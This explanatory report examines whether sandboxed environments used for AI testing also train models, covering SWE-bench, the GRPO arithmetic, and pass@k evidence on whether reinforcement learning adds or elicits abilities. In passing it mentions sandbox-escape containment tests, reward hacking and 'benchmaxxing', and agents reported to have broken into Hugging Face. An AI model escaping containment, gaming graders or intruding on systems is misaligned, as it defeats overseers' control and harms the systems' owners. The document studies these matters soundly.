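# Whether sandboxed training environments speed up AI capability gains or only measure them

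## How one sandboxed environment can serve as a test or as training

A sandboxed environment is an isolated computer setting in which an AI model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Developers can record the scores to evaluate what the model can do, or use them to train the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. The computers, tasks and scoring program can be the same in both cases, which is why people disagree about whether the growing supply of these environments makes AI systems more capable or mostly shows how capable they already are.

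The word "sandbox" refers to the isolation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes sandboxes as settings that limit a model's access to outside systems and data, so that evaluators can watch what it does without real-world harm. According to AISI, its evaluation software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox, as does the model, and sends commands in at the model's request. The sandbox therefore confines the effects of the model's actions. Lawyers and officials use the term "regulatory sandbox" for an unrelated legal arrangement in which a regulator lets companies try out a product under supervision. It need not involve an isolated computer.

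### A repository with a bug

A model might be asked to fix a known bug in a software project that has a suite of tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments, give this example in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The environment consists of the actions open to the model (reading files, editing them, running commands) and the setting that determines what those actions do, here an operating system and a copy of the code. The task consists of an objective, "fix this bug", and a grader, here a program that runs the tests and returns a score. One complete attempt, from the first command to the score, is called a rollout.

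Terminology varies. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and the full record of it a "transcript". Barber and Denain note that some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single container holding a single task.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) originally built *SWE-bench*, the best-known collection of such tasks, as a test. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and also touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The tests that went from failing to passing check whether the problem is fixed, and a median of 51 further tests per task check that the rest of the software still works.

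A model's fix must pass all of these tests, so each rollout scores either 1 or 0. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that even a partial fix counts as a failure.

To evaluate a model that works step by step in the repository, the evaluator starts a fresh container with the code as it stood before the fix and gives the model the bug report. The model issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and the software runs it in the container and returns the output before the model issues the next one. When the model submits its fix, the grader runs the tests. The evaluator records the score, deletes the container and starts again on the same task or the next one. After all 2,294 tasks, the evaluator has the percentage the model resolved, and the model's weights are unchanged. Claude 2, the best performer in 2023, resolved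 1.96% of the tasks in a simpler set-up, where the model saw selected files and wrote its fix in one attempt.

Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often run a model on the same task several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Evaluators also build tests like the bug-fixing one for dangerous skills. A dangerous-capability test measures an ability that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Evaluators usually switch off some of the model's safeguards for the test, because a refusal would hide the ability. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Inspect, mentions setting up network hosts for a cybersecurity evaluation as one reason to use a sandbox. A containment test examines the sandbox itself, checking whether it keeps a model's actions inside.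 AISI has published a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench, which puts the sandbox under test inside a second, hardened one. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is evidence about what the model could do to somebody else's systems. If a model breaks out during a containment test, that is evidence about the evaluator's own sandbox, so it bears on every other test that relies on the same kind of isolation.

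### The same tasks as training

To train a model instead of testing it, the developer can keep the container, the bug report and the tests, and change only how the score is used. In reinforcement learning (RL), the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems.

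GRPO begins with several attempts at the same task. The group's average serves as the yardstick, and each attempt receives an "advantage" that expresses how far it did better or worse than its siblings:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from all the scores in its group. Suppose the model tries to fix the bug 8 times and succeeds twice. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (Some software uses n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the text of the two successful attempts more probable and the text of the six failed ones less probable.

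Had only one attempt in 8 succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so an unusual success changes the weights more than a routine one. The method also assigns credit crudely. Because each rollout gets a single score at the end, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in it receives the same advantage. A pointless command in a successful attempt is reinforced as strongly as the edit that fixed the bug, and the effect of pointless commands averages out only over many groups.

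Each round of training also changes the model only slightly, because GRPO stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set limit. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012, while the limit hardly affects a token already at 0.9. The researchers raised the upper limit to 28% because the usual setting held back rare choices. A behaviour that the model almost never shows therefore needs many rounds of reinforcement before it becomes common.

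If all 8 attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The same happens if all 8 succeed, because every score is 1 and so is the mean. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, which would mean dividing zero by zero, so *DRIFT* (2026) follows the usual convention of assigning such a group an advantage of zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses a version of the method that omits the division and keeps only r − mean, and groups with identical scores still contribute nothing. The model has completed 8 rollouts, but their scores give the training program no basis for reinforcing one over another.

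Problems that a model always or never solves can still change its weights, because GRPO in its original form also pulls the model gently back towards an earlier version of itself, regardless of the scores. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect using 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. When the model was trained on these problems, the pull dominated the updates. It keeps the model close to the earlier version but does not improve it at the task.

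Developers can also add information that the final score lacks. *TRCA* (2026) grades the individual steps of a rollout, so it can rank eight failed attempts if some got further than others. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts how much it provides until some attempts succeed. The training signal is zero in the bug-fixing example because the model works unaided and its attempts are graded only at the end.

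### Why trainers want a pass rate of a few per cent

Barber and Denain report that several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3% on a task, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all n rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 contains at least one success about 73% of the time, and a group of 8 only about 15% of the time.

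The table gives the chance that a group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, which is what GRPO needs.

| Pass rate on the task | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

Real group sizes span this range. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*, and the *DAPO* team sampled 16. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run that resembles the left-hand column. The model's pass rate had fallen to 2% with groups of 8. By the same formula, about 85% of its groups carried no signal, and the model was barely changing.

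A larger group is the obvious remedy, but a group of 64 needs eight times as many rollouts as a group of 8. *DAPO* instead keeps sampling and discards every group with identical scores until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. After this step was added to the recipe, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any single change. The changes were cumulative, so part of that gain may depend on the earlier ones.

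A second reason for the floor of 2–3% is that a task no attempt has ever solved may be impossible, because the instructions omit something or the tests are wrong. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is worrying unless a person has solved the task blind. The floor is still a rule of thumb. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, reasoning that the ones that look impossible become learnable as the model improves on the others. The same advice includes a ceiling of about 70%, at which one might replace a task with a harder one. Signal alone does not explain that ceiling, since a group of 8 attempts at a 70% pass rate still contains both successes and failures about 94% of the time. A more likely reason is that the computing time would be more useful elsewhere.

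These numbers apply to each task separately, and a benchmark's overall score can hide them. Claude 2's 1.96% on SWE-bench could in principle mean that it solved every task one time in fifty. About 73% of groups of 64 attempts would then contain a success to reinforce, whatever the task. The same score could also mean that it solved 45 tasks reliably and the others never, in which case it would have learned almost nothing from the collection by this method.

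A test and a training task therefore need different things from the same environment. A result of 0 out of 8 is useful to an evaluator because it suggests that the model cannot do the task, or not often (a model with a true pass rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time), but it is wasted computation for a trainer using GRPO. So an environment can be a useful test for one generation of models but useless for training it, and then become useful for training the next generation without any change to its code.

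### Three uses, and what becomes of the saved rollouts

Researchers were building environments for both training and testing before language models could use computers. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned hundreds of Atari 2600 games into tasks for learning programs. In each trial, a program trained on a game for 5,000 episodes and was then evaluated on the same game for 500 episodes with learning switched off. The team used five games for tuning and 50 others for the final comparison, to guard against methods that suited only the games they were tuned on. One method did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the other 50.

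*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put many environments behind a common interface. A program sends an action, and the environment returns an observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. The designers chose to specify the environment but not the agent, so the interface works the same way whether or not the agent learns from the reward. Gym had public scoreboards but no hidden test set. The designers recognized this weakness and asked users to publish descriptions of their methods, so that others could judge whether a high score came from overfitting, that is, from fitting the particular test problems too closely. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library's maintained successor.

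Barber and Denain list three uses for today's environments: RL, benchmarking, and supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts. RL is by far the most common. An employee of a start-up estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as numerous as those for benchmarks. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects attempts that solved the task and trains a model to reproduce them, much as it would train on text written by people.

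Supervised training needs one good rollout per task, whereas GRPO needs several that differ in score. The good rollout can come from a different model. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model attempted bug-fixing tasks, and a weaker "student" model trained only on the rollouts that solved them. This avoids the problem GRPO has when every rollout in a group fails, because a student with a pass rate of zero can still learn from the stronger model's successes. Developers can also combine the two methods. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model with RL, selected good outputs for a round of supervised training, and then ran RL again.

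A few hundred successful rollouts can be enough to improve a model. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced a training counterpart to SWE-bench, with real bug reports and executable tests. Fine-tuning on successful rollouts from it kept improving the model up to 491 rollouts, when the sampling budget ran out, though tasks remained. For comparison, a model that solves a quarter of SWE-bench produces more than 570 successful rollouts in a single evaluation.

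That comparison matters because evaluators keep transcripts, which in Anthropic's sense contain the outputs, reasoning, commands and intermediate results of an attempt. Keeping only the transcripts that the grader scored as successes produces the kind of dataset that *SWE-smith* used for training. *SWE-smith* generated its attempts for that purpose, so it demonstrates the method but not the reuse of an evaluation. The evaluation itself doesn't change the model's weights, so "this was only a test" is true at the time, but it can become false months later if a developer trains on the transcripts, even if the model being trained is a different one. RL is less exposed to this delayed reuse because GRPO samples new attempts from the current model, but it can still use the same tasks and grader.

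Current software is designed to make it easy to switch an environment between testing and training. In November 2025, Merrill and Shaw released a new version of a popular benchmark of command-line tasks and Harbor, a package for evaluating agents and improving them through supervised training or RL (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). NovaSky, which develops a training library that works with Harbor, describes a Harbor task as a folder with an instruction, a recipe for the container and a test script that writes the reward. OpenEnv's *Environments*, a public catalogue, lists the Atari games and Terminal-Bench 2 alongside environments meant for RL training. Prime Intellect, which runs another such hub, calls RL environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)".

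A company with a hub to fill has reason to put the claim that strongly. The claim describes the software accurately but leaves out the history of the tasks. A test is held out only if its tasks, and close copies of them, have stayed out of training, and nobody can establish that from the files in the folder. Jimenez and colleagues kept training and test data separate from the start by drawing the 19,000 training examples they released from 37 projects, none of which were among the 12 in the test. Whether the test remains held out for a given model depends on what that model's developer has since done with the public tasks and any rollouts it saved.

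## The main views on what training in environments adds

The same folder of tasks can test a model or train it, so "environments speed up AI" is an ambiguous statement. It can mean any of these:

- A model that trains in an environment gets better at something.
- Training in environments is a main cause of recent progress at the frontier, that is, among the most capable models.
- Building environments for tests makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.

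Comparing a model before and after training is enough to check whether it improved, and all the views below are compatible with improvement. People disagree about whether training improves the trained task, closely related tasks, or general ability.

Showing that training in environments drives frontier progress requires much more evidence, because a frontier model's abilities also come from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and from the time it spends reasoning before it answers. To separate these effects, an outsider would need to know how the model would have scored with less RL, which developers rarely publish.

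Whether tests speed up progress depends on how fast AI would have progressed if evaluators had built fewer of them, which nobody can observe. Training in environments could be the main cause of progress even if tests contribute nothing, since labs order most environments for training rather than testing. Tests could also speed up progress without any RL, for instance if a lab responds to a bad score by adding different text to its pretraining data.

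### Environments as a source of capability and a bottleneck

The people most convinced that environments matter cite recent AI progress. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Patel and Kourabi, two analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed to rising scores and falling costs on software engineering tests and called RL "the reason for this progress". Barber and Denain date the start of this progress to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They also quote the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on many verifiable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

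On this view, computing power for RL is only as useful as the tasks it runs on. Barber and Denain report prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 per task and cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The computing wasted on a bad task can therefore cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", and cite the researcher Kevin Lu's argument that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress.

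Text for pretraining was already on the internet, but somebody has to build most RL tasks. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), by Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, estimates the size of that job. DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. The RL stage used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and a budget comparable to frontier pretraining would be about a thousand times larger. If the number of attempts per problem and of passes through the data stays the same, a thousand times as many tasks would be needed, or about 6,000 years of work. The founders settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, comparable to the total labour behind *Grand Theft Auto V*, and warn that the assumption about attempts and passes may not hold.

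They would fill the gap with "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Existing software is plentiful, and the grader only has to compare the two programs' behaviour, though writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering.

Many of those who make this case, including Mechanize, sell environments. Bing Liu, who also locates the bottleneck in building environments, is head of research at Scale AI, a data company, and many of Barber and Denain's interviewees work at start-ups that sell environments. The buyers' behaviour is harder to dismiss. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is small beside the cost of computing for OpenAI's research and development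 in 2026, which they put at around $19 billion, but building environments could still be a bottleneck. The interviewees say that good tasks are hard to produce in quantity because it is difficult to manage the task writers and check their work, and one founder said that this was what limited the company's revenue.

Barnett and his co-authors are also making a forecast. In June 2025 they wrote that the capabilities RL then produced "generalize poorly". They expected training across thousands of varied environments to fix this, much as scale had enabled the language model GPT-3 to handle tasks it hadn't been trained for.

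### The claim that OpenAI used one base model from o1 to GPT-5

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, makes the boldest case that RL drives frontier progress. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that its gains over 18 months came from "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone". (A base model is what pretraining produces; "post-training" covers the later stages, including RL.) If the base model did stay the same, the gains must have come from what was added after pretraining.

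SemiAnalysis states this as a fact and names no source, so it is best treated as its own inference. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out, describes the family tree of these models as a secret and tries to reconstruct it from their knowledge cutoffs (the date after which a model knows little about the world) and their prices, since bigger models cost more to run. The group's best guess was that the o3 OpenAI previewed in December 2024 came from GPT-4o, but that the o3 it released in April 2025 came from a newer base, GPT-4.1. The group's guesses are fallible too. Its leading candidate for GPT-5 was the much larger GPT-4.5 with post-training, but Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less computing to train than GPT-4.5.

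Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, gives knowledge cutoffs of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI must have added later text at some stage. It could have pretrained a new model or continued training the old one on newer text (called mid-training). AI Futures Project considers a base model updated this way effectively new, but SemiAnalysis may not, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same base model.

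Some of it is substantive, though. Mid-training isn't RL, and Kourabi and Patel themselves report that OpenAI feeds pooled data from its various programmes into mid-training, which improves performance generally. That is hard to reconcile with the word "alone". Environments might still have contributed to the gains, because the same article describes labs saving the logs of earlier runs in simulated websites and feeding them back into training. The models would then be learning from saved rollouts in a way closer to supervised learning than to RL.

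The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* provided partial support in April 2026. If the headline is right, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without a complete retraining. The article gives no source for the claim and doesn't identify the base those models shared. A cautious reading is that OpenAI probably made large gains for more than a year without pretraining a new flagship from scratch, and that nobody outside the company can say how much RL, mid-training and letting models think for longer each contributed.

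SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI doesn't show that RL mattered most at every company. Kourabi and Patel credit pretraining with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, and they estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much computing as its pretraining. RL could still have mattered a lot at Google, because a small share of the computing can produce a large share of the gain. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $2 million of post-training with the new methods makes up for a cut in pretraining from $200 million to $20 million.

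### RL as a way to bring out what pretraining put there

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL by pass@k. They and the researchers who build on their work think RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally.

The way GRPO works makes this view quite plausible. GRPO needs some successful outputs to reinforce, and at the start of training these can come only from the base model, using what it learned from text. If the base model could already produce the correct solution, a user could have found it by sampling many times and checking the results. On this view, training saves the user that effort but doesn't add a new ability.

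Someone who holds this view can still believe that RL is a main cause of recent progress. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently. It finishes the whole job about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 99%, it finishes about nine times in ten. The earlier model arguably had the ability already, but nobody would have paid for it. Greater reliability alone can account for most of the improvement users notice.

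The view has stronger implications for the limits of RL. If RL only draws on what pretraining supplied, better environments will eventually stop helping until someone pretrains a better base model. AI Futures Project quotes a compatible claim from OpenAI, that as pretraining makes models more knowledgeable, they become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". AI Futures Project didn't find that argument particularly compelling. It also raised the possibility that the quality of the training data and reward signal determines the limit, in which case better tasks and graders would raise it and a larger base model might help less. At the time, it considered the evidence inconclusive.

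It may also be wrong to treat the base model as the source of every success, because each round of training slightly changes the model that makes the next attempts. The changed model may solve a task that its predecessor never did, and the next round can reinforce that solution. The interviewee who advised mixing apparently impossible tasks with easier ones was relying on this process. Over many rounds, it could lead to solutions that the base model would not have produced in any practical number of attempts. The pass@k studies try to test whether it does.

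### Gains that stay close to the trained tasks

A third group accepts that RL produces real improvements but doubts that they generalize very far. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now works at Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He found it puzzling that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second.

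Sutskever offered two explanations. The one he called more whimsical was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that people choose RL environments with evals in mind. Pretraining used all the data, so nobody had to choose it, but RL requires someone to decide which environments to build. Companies have whole teams producing them, Sutskever said, "from what I hear". He suggested that these people inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good scores on release day. He presented the whole account only as a possible explanation for the gap.

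The explanation also assumes that models generalize badly. If practice on one kind of problem made a model better at everything, choosing that problem with a benchmark in mind would hardly matter. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. Patel saw two possible responses. One, which Mechanize is pursuing, is to widen the range of environments until it covers judgement and taste as well as competition problems. The other is to find a method that lets models learn more from each environment.

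We can't tell from labs' purchases which side is right. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of simulated websites for training its ChatGPT Agent. That could be because skill on one shopping site doesn't carry over easily to others, or because variety teaches a model to cope with unfamiliar sites. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities. This is direct testimony about transfer, but the founder sells other kinds of task.

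More recent evidence points to some transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that model developers are unlikely to have used in post-training. Models also do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test of writing large software packages from scratch. These results rule out the extreme version of the view, in which a model improves only on the tasks it practised. Epoch considers it an open question whether the gains extend to work less similar to the training tasks, especially where success is hard to check.

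The economic half of Sutskever's puzzle is weaker than it was in 2025. By April 2026 The Next Web put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $30 billion, up from $9 billion. That makes it hard to argue that high scores come with little practical value, although Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly hand over only part of a task. Three days after the interview appeared, The Decoder (2025) reported Sutskever's clarification that current methods would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

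### Measuring and improving as separate acts

Many evaluators argue that building a test does not add to capability. In their view, models improve only when a developer chooses to train on the tasks or on saved rollouts, and that choice is the developer's responsibility. Test results also have uses other than training. Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks to learn how AI will affect the world, suggests that cybersecurity tests were arguably already showing cause for alarm before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

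On this view, Sutskever's story is about developers, because the lab, rather than the benchmark's designers, chooses to build its training around a published benchmark. Dwarkesh Patel joked in the same conversation that researchers fixated on evaluations were the ones really doing the reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Epoch uses the industry term "benchmaxxing" for when developers prioritize high scores over the abilities those scores are supposed to measure.

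This is a good answer to who is responsible, but a weaker one to whether tests speed up progress, because one act can cause another and still be separate from it. Work on tests could contribute to training in several ways. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, and one of their interviewees thought that the people best at making training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". MirrorCode, which Epoch uses as a test, closely resembles the replication tasks that Mechanize proposed for training. None of this shows how much tests sped up progress, since a lab that wanted coding tasks could have extracted them from public software without waiting for a benchmark.

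Epoch's secrecy about its puzzle game shows that evaluators can take steps to keep measuring AI capabilities separate from training them, but that doing so takes work.

### The facts in dispute

Knowing a few facts would resolve much of the disagreement, including whether a model trained with RL solves tasks that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. If it rarely does, the deflationary view is right about where abilities come from, and an evaluator could learn much of what later training will bring out by thoroughly eliciting the base model.

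Another question is how far the gains reach. Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, even across unrelated subjects. An increase in general ability could explain this. Companies could also be buying training data for every subject and improving each one separately, which would produce the same pattern with hardly any transfer between subjects. Tests far from anything a developer trained on could distinguish these explanations, provided that models have no other reason to do badly on them.

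The share of frontier progress that belongs to RL is harder to estimate, and it can't be inferred from how much computing labs devote to RL. Sutskever had gathered from posts on Twitter that labs now use more computing for RL than for pretraining, but he added that long rollouts use a lot of it and each yields relatively little learning. It would help if a developer compared its own models that share a base and differ only in the amount and variety of their RL.

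Assessing the claim that tests speed up progress requires knowing what labs would have trained on if a given benchmark had never appeared, which is not known. Evidence could come from the timing of labs' orders, the resemblance between training tasks and published tests, or staff who chose the tasks, but not from better measurements of the models.

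## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

To find out whether RL has given a model a new ability, researchers usually give the trained model and its base model many attempts at the same problems and compare their pass@k scores. Making exactly k attempts at each problem and noting whether any succeeded would give a noisy estimate. They therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones and calculate

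pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed, so the fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no success. A model that succeeds in 2 of 256 attempts at a problem has a pass@1 of 0.8%, a pass@8 of about 6% and a pass@128 of about 75%. Its pass@256 is 100%, because the only set of 256 attempts includes both successes. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

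### A higher pass@1 with a lower pass@256

Suppose a base model and its trained version attempt each of four benchmark problems 256 times. The base model solves them 128, 32, 4 and 2 times, and the trained version solves them 256, 192, 64 and 0 times.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 8 | 46% | 73% |
| 64 | 78% | 75% |
| 256 | 100% | 75% |

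With one attempt, the trained model does three times as well as the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves all four problems and the trained model solves three.

Researchers call this pattern sharpening. The trained model is more reliable at problems its base model sometimes solved, but it solves no new ones. Under GRPO, only about 6% of 8-attempt groups on the fourth problem initially contain a success, so that problem rarely contributes to training, while the other three keep changing the weights. If RL had taught the model something new, it would probably solve some problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts.

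*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. It compared trained models with the base models they were trained from on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The mathematics models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

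In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, trained problems | Pass@256, trained problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
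| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in held-out pass@256 came late. By step 150, held-out pass@1 had risen by 15 points and pass@256 had fallen by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, held-out pass@1 rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16 points over those 300 steps, so the model was increasingly fitting the specific problems it trained on.

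The claim that RL narrows what a model can solve is less well supported than the claim that it adds little. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on held-out problems, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six slightly exceeded the base model's 96.2%. But for all six, the gain at 256 attempts was far smaller than the gain at one.

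The problems each model solved also suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. RL makes a model's output less varied, which could by itself reduce its chance of finding an answer by luck, so they raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's. This closed only part of the gap. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model and found that the base model was already likely to produce them, though they tested only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger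 model's outputs, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every k, so comparing models across k can detect a gain when there is one.

These experiments mostly graded a single answer. The models didn't run commands, read the output and try again, as they would in a sandboxed environment. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction might let RL add abilities the base model lacks, and their results don't rule it out.

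### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, give striking evidence that a model's score can improve without the model learning anything from its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and replaced the correct grades with progressively worse ones.

| How the grader awarded a point | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
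| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| The answer is in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random grades contained no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified part of it. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. Training with bad rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to around 90% or more. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

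Random rewards don't cancel out, even though GRPO's advantages average zero, because of the limit on how far a token's probability may move. The limit cuts off upward and downward changes unevenly, and on average it favours text the model was already likely to write. When the team removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that training of this kind mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

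Spurious rewards mostly failed to improve models outside the Qwen family. Llama 3 models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed flat or got worse when Shao and colleagues trained them on these rewards. OLMo2 improved significantly only with correct grades. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited much less on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, than on AIME 2024. Spurious rewards changed its AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while the random reward added 10.2 points on AIME 2024.

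That difference between years suggests that memorization is another source of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to data contamination, meaning test problems had leaked into the model's earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. If so, some of the improvement came from recalling answers rather than choosing better methods.

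Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the base model's score with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples. If it doesn't, training may only be teaching the model to answer in the expected way.

Correct grades are still useful. When Qwen was trained with them, its use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. It also improved when answers containing Python earned no reward. Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers should test RL methods on several model families, because a large gain on Qwen alone may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

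### What pass@k can miss

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve 0.1% of the problems with one attempt, about 12% with 128 and about 64% with 1,024, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used on this test. This may favor base models, whose output is more varied, because a model trained with reinforcement learning that keeps repeating one wrong answer makes fewer different guesses.

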